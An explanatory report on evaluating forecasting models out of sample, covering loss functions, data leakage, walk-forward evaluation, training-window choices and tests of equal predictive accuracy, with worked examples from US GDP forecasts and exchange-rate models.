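# Out-of-sample testing of forecasting models: time-ordered validation, walk-forward evaluation and tests of equal predictive accuracy

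## What does it mean to test a forecast out of sample?

A forecast is a statement, made at a known date, about a quantity whose value nobody knows yet. Central banks forecast inflation, shops forecast sales, and grid operators forecast electricity demand. Most of them have several methods to choose from. The standard way to choose is out-of-sample testing, in which a researcher fits each method to one stretch of data, uses it to forecast a later stretch, and compares the errors.

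Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the theory, and machine-learning researchers took it up later, sometimes with difficulty. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) wrote *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* as a tutorial for them after regularly coming across papers with misleading benchmarks or unsuitable error measures, including prize-winners at top conferences and journals.

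### One forecast and its loss

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia polls a panel of professional economic forecasters every quarter. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, published on 15 May 2026, the median panelist expected US real GDP to grow at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the third quarter.

The **forecast origin** is the date when the forecaster makes the forecast, in this case mid-May. The forecast may use only information available by then. The **horizon**, $h$, is the number of periods between the origin and the outcome, in this case one quarter, so $h = 1$. The symbol $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ denotes the forecast of the outcome $y_{t+h}$ from origin $t$.

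Three months later, the panel's median forecast for the same quarter had risen to 2.5 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). The quarter was under way by then, so the forecast horizon had shrunk to zero.

In late October, the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that output grew at a rate of 3.4 percent, so the May forecast missed by 1.2 percentage points and the later one by 0.9.

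A **loss function** turns an error into a cost. Squared error multiplies the error by itself, which gives 1.44 for the May forecast and 0.81 for the later one. Absolute error drops the sign, which gives 1.2 and 0.9. Averages of these over many forecasts are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error. To compare two forecasts of one outcome, a researcher subtracts one loss from the other:

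$$d_{t+h} = L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(1)}_{t+h|t}\right) - L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(2)}_{t+h|t}\right)$$

This is the **loss differential**, in the notation of *ForeComp* (2026), a paper on a software package for comparing forecasts. A positive value means forecast 2 had the smaller loss. With the May forecast as forecast 1 and the later one as forecast 2, the differential is 0.63 in squared error and 0.3 in absolute error.

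The Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its growth figure to 4.3 percent about four weeks after the first release, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Both forecasts looked worse against the revised figure, though neither had changed.

| Outcome | Error, May forecast | Error, later forecast | Differential, squared error | Differential, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
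| 3.4 (first estimate) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
| 4.3 (second estimate) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.3 |

The revision nearly doubles the later forecast's advantage in squared error but does not change its advantage in absolute error. The later forecast's advantage is unsurprising, since the panel had three more months of information when it made that forecast. A fair comparison of two forecasters would use the same forecast origin and horizon for both.

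The choice of loss can also change which forecast ranks first. For example, a quantity might have a two-thirds chance of being 0 and a one-third chance of being 6. Always forecasting 0 gives an average absolute error of 2 and an average squared error of 12. Always forecasting 2, the mean, gives an average absolute error of about 2.7 and an average squared error of 8. Squared error rewards a forecast of the mean and absolute error rewards a forecast of the median, so which forecast is more accurate depends on the loss. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), which compares some two dozen methods on sales data from an online marketplace, treats the general point as long settled. People still overlook it. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank all methods by absolute error when only the papers' own method was trained to minimise it.

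### Training window and test period

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so a test needs many. Suppose a researcher has 120 quarters of inflation data and fits her model to the first 80. These quarters are the **training window**, whose length is $R = 80$, and the remaining 40 are the **test period**. At quarter 80 she forecasts quarter 81, at quarter 81 she forecasts quarter 82, and so on to the end, which gives her $P = 40$ forecasts.

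Longer horizons cost her a few. If she forecasts four quarters ahead, her first forecast from quarter 80 is for quarter 84, and she ends up with 37. In general, with $T$ observations in all,

$$P = T - R - h + 1$$

Dividing the data is difficult because a longer test period $P$ gives more evidence about accuracy, while a longer estimation period $R$ gives better estimates of the model's coefficients and so probably better forecasts. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, found the literature "largely silent" on the best split. Quarterly economic series are rarely long enough for both. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) also raises the concern that a short test period undermines statistical approximations that hold only in large samples.

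### Forecasts before the fact and after it

The Philadelphia panel's forecasts give a true out-of-sample test because the bank published them before anyone could know the outcome, and nobody can improve them afterwards.

Most tests in the literature are **pseudo-out-of-sample tests**, in which the test data are later than the training window but already available to the researcher. Stock and Watson (2003) give an example in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*. To "forecast" the first quarter of 1990, a researcher estimates her model on data through the last quarter of 1989 and then produces the forecast "just as she would were it truly 1989:IV". She repeats this one quarter at a time through the rest of the sample.

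Every step in producing a forecast, including the choice of model, must use only data available at the forecast date. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* applies this rule to 215 monthly US economic series, covering every coefficient, every preliminary test and every weight for combining forecasts. Researchers simulate forecasts in this way because, as Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out, there are too few recorded survey forecasts to sustain a literature, whereas anyone with a data set can produce simulated ones.

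Careful cut-off dates cannot keep hindsight out of the simulation, because the researcher remembers what happened. In the second-quarter 2026 survey, the panel's forecast of consumer price inflation for that quarter jumped to 6.0 percent, from 2.7 percent in the previous survey. Between the two surveys, US and Israeli military action against Iran had sent energy prices soaring (Inman 2026). A researcher who builds an inflation model at the end of 2026 will think to include energy prices, so hindsight can improve her test results even if she cuts her data off at the right date.

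Data revisions are the other way a simulated forecast differs from a real one. A researcher who downloads GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 today finds 4.3 percent, while a forecaster at the start of November had 3.4. A faithful simulation would use vintage data, meaning each figure as it stood at the forecast origin. According to Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, researchers rarely do this. He notes that it makes no difference for series that nobody revises, such as many financial ones, but a great deal of difference for most macroeconomic ones. Researchers must also choose which figure to score forecasts against. Stock and Watson chose the final one because they considered it the best estimate of what really happened.

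### Data with a memory

Three properties of time series make all this harder than testing, say, a classifier of photographs.

**Serial correlation** means that values close together in time resemble each other. If inflation is high this quarter, it will probably be high next quarter. Forecast errors are often serially correlated too, and at longer horizons this is almost unavoidable. A four-quarter-ahead forecast made in quarter 80 and another made in quarter 81 both miss the surprises in quarters 82 to 84, so their errors tend to have the same sign. As a result, 37 such errors contain less information than 37 unrelated ones would.

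A series is **stationary** if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date, meaning that any run of consecutive values has the same probability distribution wherever the run starts. Econometricians often use a weaker version, in which the mean is constant and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart in time they are.

The standard example of a series that fails both versions is the random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random shock. If the shocks are normally distributed around zero, no forecast can beat the **naive forecast**, which repeats the last known value. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that any lead over the naive forecast on such a series is due to chance. Stock prices come close to random walks, so a comparison on stock prices that omits the naive forecast shows very little.

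A **structural break** is a sudden change in how a series behaves, such as a lasting shift in its average level. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) explain why economic series keep changing. Statistical agencies redefine what they measure, and their budgets and directors change. Legislators rewrite the rules of trade, and traders buy better computers. They find it implausible that the relations useful for forecasting are the same as they were twenty years earlier.

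A structural break can be hard to recognise while it is happening. The May 2026 panel forecast inflation of 6.0 percent in the second quarter, 3.0 percent in the third and 2.5 percent in the fourth, so the median panelist expected a spike rather than a break.

### Better, or lucky?

Diebold opens his paper by comparing two sources of inflation forecasts, the Philadelphia survey and the market for inflation-indexed bonds, whose prices imply an expected rate of inflation. In his hypothetical example, the survey's mean squared error over some period is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92. Such situations arise in practice, and most people would conclude that the survey forecasts better.

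The survey's squared error is about 6 percent lower than the bond market's, but one quarter could erase that lead. If the comparison covers 40 quarters (Diebold does not give a number), a gap of 0.12 per quarter adds up to 4.8. Suppose that in one quarter where the two did equally well, the survey had instead missed by three points and the bond market by two. The survey's total would rise by 9 − 4 = 5 relative to the bond market's, which is more than the lead. A three-point miss is plausible, since the panel's own forecast can move by 3.3 points between one survey and the next.

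One of the two sources had to come out ahead in any case, even if they were equally good. The problem is to tell a lead that reflects real superiority from one that reflects luck, and statisticians approach it through a **null hypothesis**, a default claim that they hold on to unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. For two forecasts, the null is **equal predictive accuracy**: the expected loss differential is zero,

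$$H_0: E[d_{t+h}] = 0.$$

Even if this null is true, the survey and the bond market could produce 1.80 and 1.92 in a particular period. The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test, which Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, is the best-known way to check whether the null is plausible given such a difference.

Any such test can wrongly find a difference between equally accurate forecasts or miss a real one. A cruder test, which only counts how often each forecast is closer to the outcome, illustrates both errors. Suppose a researcher compares two forecasts over 100 quarters and declares them unequal if either wins at least 60. If each has an even chance of winning every quarter, she will wrongly declare them unequal about 5.7 percent of the time. This rate is the **size** of the test. If one has a 60 percent chance of winning each quarter, she will detect the difference about 54 percent of the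 time, which is the test's **power**. If she requires 65 wins instead, the size falls to about 0.4 percent, but the power falls to about 18 percent.

These figures assume that each quarter's result is independent of the last. If wins come in runs because the errors are serially correlated, 60 wins out of 100 will happen by luck more often, and the true size will be above 5.7 percent without the researcher noticing. Most researchers aim for a size of 5 percent by convention, but the true size of their test may differ.

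### Forecasts, models and methods

A forecast and a model are different things, though this report has so far used the terms almost interchangeably. Much of the argument in this field comes from people who test one and draw conclusions about the other.

A forecast is a number with a date attached. Diebold stresses that it need not come from a model, since bond prices, prediction markets and expert judgment all produce forecasts. When there is a model, outsiders may not know it. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) note in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that the sample sizes and strategies behind the Philadelphia panel's forecasts are generally unknown.

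A model is an equation, or a family of equations, with coefficients to estimate. Giacomini and White define a **forecasting method** as the model together with the procedure for estimating it and the stretch of data used. They make this distinction because a good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecisely estimated or change over time.

Suppose a series equals a constant, 0.2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Model A wrongly sets the constant to zero. Model B estimates it by averaging the last $R$ observations. The noise contributes $2^2 = 4$ to each model's expected squared error. Model A's wrong constant adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the imprecision of Model B's average adds $4/R$.

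With 40 observations, model B's expected squared error is 4.10 and model A's is 4.04, so the false model gives better forecasts. With 400 observations, model B's error falls to 4.01, which is lower than model A's. If the true constant were known, model B's error would be 4.00.

B is the better model because it can match the truth and A cannot, but A is the better method when there are 40 observations to learn from. Either set of forecasts might come out ahead in any particular test period of 40 quarters, because the difference in accuracy is small relative to the noise.

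Clark and McCracken make the same division when they separate accuracy at the true coefficients from accuracy at the estimated ones. Demetrescu and colleagues sort the existing tests along similar lines. One group, which starts with Diebold and Mariano, takes the forecasts as given and so evaluates the whole method. The other, which goes back to a 1996 paper by Kenneth West, allows for estimation error and comes closer to evaluating the model. Diebold himself thinks much of the later literature mistakenly used a tool for comparing forecasts to compare models.

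Someone who has to issue a forecast next quarter usually needs to judge the whole method, including how the coefficients are estimated, because she will have to estimate them from limited data. Two analysts who fit the same equation, one to ten years of data and the other to thirty, are therefore using different methods, and a test may well favour one over the other.

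## Why must the test data come later than the training data?

The test data must come later than the training data because a forecaster has no observations from after the forecast origin, and because the series may stop behaving as it did in the training window. A model's errors on its training data are too small, because the researcher chose the coefficients to make them small, so she needs different data for the test. She could get it by setting aside 40 of her 120 quarters at random before fitting, but the model could then be trained on quarters that follow the ones it is tested on.

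### What fitting does to the errors

Hansen and Timmermann work out how much fitting flatters a model, using a standard regression with $n$ observations and $k$ predictors:

$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ holds the outcomes, each column of $X$ holds one predictor, $\beta$ holds the coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. To simplify the algebra, the predictors are scaled so that $X'X = I$, meaning the columns are orthogonal and the squares in each column sum to 1.

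Suppose the predictors are useless, so that every true coefficient is zero. The true model always forecasts zero, and its squared errors add up to $n$ on average. A researcher who does not know this estimates the coefficients by least squares. Her estimate for predictor $j$ is $u_j = x_j'\varepsilon$, which measures how far the noise happens to line up with that predictor. It is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Fitting removes this part of the noise from her errors, so her sum of squared errors is lower than the true model's by

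$$G_{\text{in}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j^2 \sim \chi^2_k$$

The sum of the squares of $k$ independent standard normal draws has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom and mean $k$. Squares cannot be negative, so the fitted model always does better on the training data than the true model.

She then applies the same coefficients to a fresh sample, with the same predictor values but new noise. Let $v_j$ be the part of the new noise that lines up with predictor $j$. The true model has an error of $v_j$ along that predictor and hers has an error of $v_j - u_j$, so her gain is now

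$$G_{\text{out}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[v_j^2 - (v_j - u_j)^2\right] = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j^2 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j v_j$$

The last term averages to zero because the old noise and the new noise are independent. The rest is the same chi-squared amount with a minus sign. On average, she gains $k$ on the training data and loses $k$ on fresh data, so the expected gap is $2k$, in units of the error variance.

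With four useless predictors and 50 observations, the sample size in Hansen and Timmermann's simulations, the figures are:

| | Expected sum of squared errors | Per observation |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 50 | 1.00 |
| Fitted model, training data | 46 | 0.92 |
| Fitted model, fresh data | 54 | 1.08 |

In one training sample out of twenty, the fitted model beats the true one by more than 9.49. On fresh data it wins by any margin at all only about 19 percent of the time, and it wins by more than 9.49 less than once in a thousand samples. (A researcher who searches through thousands of models can still find one that wins by luck.)

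Akaike's information criterion, a common score for choosing between models, adds a penalty of 2 per coefficient to a measure of in-sample error. Hansen and Timmermann note that the $2k$ gap between in-sample error and error on fresh data motivated the criterion. In the example, adding the penalty of 8 to the in-sample error of 46 gives 54, the expected error on fresh data.

The derivation assumes that the noise in the new sample is independent of the noise in the old one and that both samples have the same true coefficients. Time series often violate both assumptions.

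### Interpolation, drift and breaks

If a series is a random walk whose shocks have a variance of 1, the naive one-day-ahead forecast has an expected squared error of 1. A researcher who trains on a random 80 percent of the days and tests on the other 20 percent has both the day before and the day after for most test days. The midpoint between those two values misses by half the difference between two shocks, so its expected squared error is 0.5. Over all test days, including those with longer gaps around them, straight-line interpolation gives about 0.58. She appears to have cut the squared error by 42 percent, although no forecast can beat the naive one on this series. Any flexible model with the date among its inputs can interpolate in this way, even if she doesn't intend it to.

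Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, illustrate the size of the effect on real data. They trained and tested a neural network on 1,462 days of temperature records. Its root mean squared error, the square root of the MSE, was 1.63 when they tested it on a random fifth of the data and 1.78 on the last fifth. With two other ways of dividing the data, random splits also gave lower errors, by about 10 percent. Some of the difference may come from the weather, because the two kinds of split use different days for testing.

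Random splits also hide changes in the data over time. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent for 90 quarters and 5 percent for the next 30, and the researcher's model forecasts the average of its training data. If she trains on the first 80 quarters, the model forecasts 2 percent and misses by three percentage points in 30 of the 40 test quarters. The shift then adds 6.75 to its mean squared error. If she picks the 80 training quarters at random, about 20 of them will come from the high-inflation period. The model will then forecast about 2.75 percent, and the shift will add only about 1.69. A forecaster at quarter 80 would have made the larger error, because she could not have trained on quarters 91 to 120. Even a time-ordered test exposes a shift only if one falls in the test period.

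### How later information reaches the model

**Leakage** occurs when information from after the forecast origin reaches the model. Shuffling the dates is the most obvious cause. Putting the test period last avoids that, but it does not prevent other kinds of leakage.

Some leaks happen while the researcher prepares the data. Suppose she divides a series by its highest value over the whole sample. If no scaled training value exceeds 0.5, the series must later reach at least twice its highest training value. A model trained on many series scaled this way can exploit the pattern.

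Choosing predictors on the full sample does similar damage. Suppose she has 200 candidate predictors that are pure noise, and keeps the five that correlate most strongly with inflation over all 120 quarters. Their correlations will typically be about 0.24 in absolute value, and on average they will be just as strong in the 40 test quarters, because she used those quarters to select the predictors. If she had chosen them using only the first 80 quarters, their expected correlation in the test period would have been zero.

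Forecasting several steps ahead causes a subtler leak. When a model forecasts four quarters ahead, each training example pairs the data at one date with the outcome four quarters later. At quarter 80, the most recent usable pair starts in quarter 76. If the training set includes every pair that starts by quarter 80, the model also trains on the outcomes of quarters 81 to 84, which it is supposed to be forecasting. Leaving a gap between the training and test data prevents this.

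Albelali and Ahmed measured a similar leak. Their network takes windows of consecutive days, usually ten, as input. Many researchers cut a series into such windows before splitting it into training and test data, so windows near the border contain days from both. They compared this with splitting first. In ten-fold cross-validation, which cuts the series into ten blocks and tests on each after training on the other nine, the leak lowered the reported error by 3.7 percent for forecasts one day ahead, 19.3 percent for two days and 20.5 percent for three. With a single time-ordered split, the leak changed the error by no more than about 3 percent in either direction, presumably because there is only one border.

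These percentages come from one network and one temperature series, and the leak-free runs at two days ahead varied a lot between repeats. They may also understate the problem, because the leaky and leak-free versions of ten-fold cross-validation both train on blocks that come after the test block, so comparing them does not measure the advantage this gives.

Researchers who line up their data by calendar date can give a model figures that had not yet been published. Third-quarter GDP growth sits in the row for the third quarter, but the first estimate does not come out until late October, so no forecaster had it at the end of September. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, examines effective exchange rates, which average a currency's value against those of its trading partners. Its data set allows for the usual delay before trade weights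 and inflation figures appear, and the paper still finds evidence of predictability in up to half of the countries. Recording when each figure appeared, and in which revision, takes more work than splitting the data at a date.

Text inputs can also leak later information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of forecasting with language models, warns that a model's ability cannot be separated from its access to information if it receives inputs that were unavailable at decision time. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measures the effect of such leakage on a language model that answers questions about past events using web pages filtered to before a cut-off date. Some of the pages that passed the search engine's date filter contained later information.

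The paper scores the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. With leak-free pages the model scored 0.24, no better than with no pages. With pages that gave away the answer, or came close, it scored 0.108. A researcher who trusted the date filter could therefore have concluded that the model forecast well, when it was barely better than answering 50 percent every time.

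Pre-training on public data can also expose a model to the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports an accuracy advantage of about 15 percentage points at medium horizons for a model that had seen 0.1 percent of the test data.

### Exchange rates and the random walk

The best-known case of models that fitted well but forecast badly comes from international economics. By the late 1970s, economists had several models that explained an exchange rate by the differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. These models fitted the data reasonably well, and Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested whether they also predicted exchange rates well out of sample.

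Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies had begun to float, to June 1981. Each month from November 1976, they re-estimated every model on the data available by then and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They forecast the dollar's rates against the mark, the yen and the pound, and a trade-weighted average of the dollar's value. They compared the models with the naive forecast, which exchange-rate economists call the random walk.

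Meese and Rogoff took care to keep later data out of their forecasts. They started from data without seasonal adjustment, because the standard adjustment methods use later months to correct earlier ones, and they re-estimated the seasonal pattern at each forecast origin. They deliberately made one exception. The economic models need next year's money supplies and interest rates to forecast an exchange rate a year ahead, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values so that bad forecasts could not be blamed on bad guesses about these inputs.

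The economic models still forecast less accurately. The table gives root mean squared errors, roughly in percent, for a version that uses price levels instead of money supplies. The "best model" is whichever of the three economic models was most accurate in each case, chosen with hindsight.

| | Random walk, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
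| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

A few of the many variants tested did beat the random walk. One model forecast the exchange rate between the yen and the mark a year ahead with an error of 16.0 percent, against 19.4 percent for the random walk. The random walk was itself a poor forecaster, with errors of 18 percent for the yen at twelve months, but no variant beat it consistently.

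Overfitting does not seem to explain the result. In a companion paper, Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research and estimated only the intercept, but the models still failed to beat a random walk at horizons under twelve months. They suspected that the relationships had shifted with the oil shocks and changes of policy, or that the models had been wrong from the start, but could not say which mattered more.

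Engel, Mark and West (2007) argued in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that out-of-sample fit was too harsh a criterion for exchange rate models. They also got better out-of-sample results by estimating across many countries at once and forecasting further ahead. Rogoff (2008) replied in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* that the original finding had proved surprisingly robust for major currencies at horizons of one month to a year. He accepted that the models did better beyond two years, and he made an exception for commodity exporters such as Australia, whose currencies move with the world prices of their exports.

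*Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024) collects 8,413 forecast errors from four decades of such studies, each expressed as a ratio to the random walk's error. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models' errors were about 4 percent larger on average. Models did better at longer horizons, as did simple linear models in which exchange rates move towards the level that equalises prices between countries. Studies in top journals tended to report better forecasts, which Jackson and Magkonis interpret as publication bias. If they are right, the true average is probably higher than 1.042.

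More flexible models have not done much better. Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, expanded standard economic predictors into 12,000 features and fitted them to eight currencies, with a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. The models fitted the training data well, but out of sample their average performance across the currencies did not beat the random walk at any strength of penalty. With one set of predictors, they did beat it for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen.

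The most favourable evidence for the economic models also shows how much the results depend on the dates used. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) regressed monthly changes in seven dollar exchange rates on interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance and measures of financial risk. The regressions explained 5 to 14 percent of the variation from 1973 to 1998 and, with one extra variable, 24 to 38 percent from 1999 to 2023. They then repeated the Meese-Rogoff exercise with a 20-year window that moved forward a month at a time. In the mid-1990s the model beat the random walk convincingly only for the Canadian dollar, but by 2023 it did so for all seven currencies.

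Engel and Wu attribute the change to central banks beginning to target inflation credibly. Like Meese and Rogoff, they gave the model the actual values of its inputs, so they showed that it fits out of sample, but not that anyone could have traded on it. They treated the yen and the Swiss franc separately because the model explains them poorly. A researcher who shuffled the months from 1973 to 2023 would have trained and tested on a mixture of both regimes, found a middling fit, and missed that the model failed for years before it began to work.

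## How is a walk-forward evaluation built?

Engel and Wu tested their exchange-rate model by fitting it to 20 years of data, making a forecast, then moving the 20-year window forward by a month and repeating the process. This is **walk-forward evaluation**, also called rolling-origin evaluation or time series cross-validation. It follows the way forecasters work, issuing a new forecast whenever new data arrive, and it produces many test forecasts from a single series.

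### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has 120 months of sales data from a shop and needs forecasts one, two and three months ahead.

1. Choose the first forecast origin. She picks month 60, which gives a first training window of $R = 60$ months.
2. Fit the model to the training window. Scaling, seasonal adjustment and the choice of predictors also belong in this step, and they may use only the same 60 months.
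3. Forecast the next $h$ months, in this case months 61, 62 and 63.
4. Score the forecasts against the outcomes, and store each loss with its origin and horizon.
5. Move the origin forward, usually by one month.
6. Refit the model, or keep its coefficients and give it only the new data.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until fewer than $h$ months remain, then average the losses separately for each horizon.

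At horizon $h$, the average loss is

$$\bar{L}_h = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h} L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}_{t+h|t}\right)$$

With $T = 120$ and $h = 3$, the last usable origin is month 117, so $P = 58$. She uses the same 58 origins at every horizon to make the averages easier to compare, although the shorter horizons would allow a few more forecasts. Her 174 forecasts cover only 60 different months. Month 70, for example, is forecast from months 67, 68 and 69, and all three forecasts miss any surprise in month 70.

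Averaging results across horizons would hide differences in how well a model forecasts at each one. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the inputs and methods that work one step ahead may be of little use 400 steps ahead, where trend and seasonality matter most.

They also warn that walk-forward code is hard to check for leakage, because each step legitimately moves data from the test period into the training window. One check is to overwrite every value after a given origin with nonsense and run the forecast again. If the forecast changes, later data are leaking into it.

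### Air travel in the 1960s

Armstrong and Grohman (1972) gave one of the earliest descriptions of the procedure in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, which compared three ways of forecasting US air travel. They started from 1962 and forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963, forecast 1964 to 1968, and repeated this one year at a time until only 1968 was left to forecast. That made 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts per method.

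Armstrong and Grohman's econometric model, whose inputs included fares, flight speeds and incomes, had an average error of 5.8 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for extending the past growth rate and 28.1 percent for the Federal Aviation Administration's expert forecasts. They rejected equal accuracy at the 1 percent level, but their test treats the 21 pairs of forecasts as independent, even though the pairs cover only six outcomes and the 1968 figure counts six times. The comparison is also limited to one market over six years.

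Each year they recalculated the growth rate from the latest ten years, but never re-estimated the econometric model's coefficients after 1962. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, distinguished these two practices. **Updating** a model means giving it new data while keeping the old coefficients, and **recalibrating** it means estimating the coefficients again. He argued that researchers had considered which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed choices like this one, and that this made their studies hard to replicate or compare.

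### Expanding, rolling and fixed windows

The simplest alternative to walking forward is a single split with a single origin. The researcher fits her model to months 1 to 60 and forecasts months 61 to 120 from month 60. This gives her only one forecast at each horizon, so if the twelve-month forecast is far off, she cannot tell whether the model is bad at forecasting that far ahead or month 72 was unusual. Organisers of forecasting contests often use this design because it lets them keep the test data secret. A contest with thousands of series has plenty of forecasts at every horizon, although they may all cover the same few weeks.

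If she walks forward instead, she has to decide which months to train on at each origin.

| Origin | Expanding window | Rolling window | Fixed window | Months forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 61–63 |
| 61 | 1–61 | 2–61 | 1–60 | 62–64 |
| 62 | 1–62 | 3–62 | 1–60 | 63–65 |
| 117 | 1–117 | 58–117 | 1–60 | 118–120 |

With a fixed window she still gives the model the latest sales figures at every origin, but she never re-estimates its coefficients.

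The choice matters most when the series changes. Suppose again that inflation averages 2 percent for 90 quarters and 5 percent for the next 30. Starting from quarter 80, the model uses the average of its training data as its forecast for the next quarter. The table shows how much the shift adds to the mean squared error over the 40 test quarters.

| Training data | Added squared error |
|---|---|
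| Fixed, first 80 quarters | 6.75 |
| Expanding, from 80 quarters | 5.11 |
| Rolling, latest 80 quarters | 4.60 |
| Rolling, latest 20 quarters | 1.61 |

The 20-quarter window adapts fully within five years, but its average is noisier in every quarter, including the stable ones. Averaging 20 quarters adds 5 percent of the noise variance to the expected squared error, compared with 1.25 percent for 80 quarters.

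An expanding window therefore suits short series and stable relationships, where data are scarce and old observations are still informative. A rolling window suits series that drift or break. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values with weights that shrink with age, so distant values have little effect. As a compromise for short series, they suggest letting the window expand until it is long enough and then rolling it.

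A fixed window suits models that are impractical to refit or are meant to stay unchanged once in use. It also shows most clearly how a model's accuracy declines over time, because refitting can hide the decline.

### How much to train on and how much to test on

With a fixed amount of data, a longer first training window leaves a shorter test period. In a regression that forecasts one month ahead, estimating $k$ coefficients from $R$ observations raises the expected squared error by a fraction $k/(R-k-1)$ if the predictors are independent and normally distributed. If the forecast errors are also independent and normal, the MSE measured over $P$ test forecasts will typically differ from its true value by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/P}$.

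| Training months, $R$ | Test forecasts, $P$ | Extra error from estimation | Typical error in the measured MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 34% | 16% |
| 60 | 60 | 20% | 18% |
| 80 | 40 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 20 | 11% | 32% |

The first row tests a badly estimated model fairly precisely, while the last row tests a better one imprecisely. The last column overstates how hard it is to compare two models, because both fail to predict many of the same surprises and those errors largely cancel.

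The split can also favour models with few coefficients. At month 120 the researcher can train on all 120 months, and estimating the regression's ten coefficients will add only about 9 percent to its expected squared error. In a test that starts at month 40, estimating them adds up to 34 percent, while estimating a single coefficient adds less than 3 percent. The regression could lose the test and still be the better choice for month 121. Starting the test later reduces this bias but leaves fewer forecasts to judge by.

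No formula sets the length of the test period, but it should cover at least one full seasonal cycle. Tashman wanted error measures that do not depend on a single phase of the business cycle, which is a reason to include both good and bad years. The researcher should also choose the split before she sees any results, because a search over split points will usually find one that makes her model look better than it is.

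### Gaps and steps

A model that forecasts several steps ahead needs a gap between its training and test data, as in the earlier four-quarter example. If the researcher forecasts three months ahead from month 60, her last usable training example starts in month 57, so she must leave out the $h - 1 = 2$ examples that start in months 58 and 59. Software that trains on every row before the test row will include them.

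Publication delays create a second gap. If sales figures arrive a month late, she has data only up to month 59 when she forecasts from month 60. Daily data raise the same problem. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from statistics that cover the whole of the current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is effectively a same-day forecast.

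A gap longer than the real delay makes the test too pessimistic, because a forecaster would have used those months. (Ordinary cross-validation needs gaps for a further reason, since it also trains on data from after the test block.)

The **step size**, $s$, is the number of periods by which the origin moves each time. The number of origins is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{T-R-h}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a step of one month the researcher has 58 origins. With a step of three she has 20, and she forecasts each month exactly once, which removes the overlap between forecasts and cuts the computing by about two thirds. With a step of twelve she has only five origins. If month 1 is a January, all five fall in December, and she only ever tests her model on January, February and March. Her results would include no Christmas sales at all.

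### Tuning inside each training window

Most models have settings the researcher must choose before fitting, such as how many past months to use as inputs. If she picks the setting with the lowest error in the test period, she has used the test data to build the model. She avoids this by running a smaller walk-forward evaluation inside each training window to choose the setting.

At month 60, she fits the model with each candidate setting to months 1 to 36 and forecasts month 39. She then moves the inner origin forward a month at a time until month 57, from which she forecasts month 60. This gives 22 forecasts per candidate. She chooses the setting with the lowest average error, refits the model to all 60 months and then forecasts month 63.

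At each outer origin, comparing five candidates takes 5 × 22 = 110 inner fits, plus one final fit. With a rolling window of 60 months and 58 outer origins, she has to fit the model 6,438 times. If she tunes only once a year and keeps the chosen setting in between, the total falls to 608.

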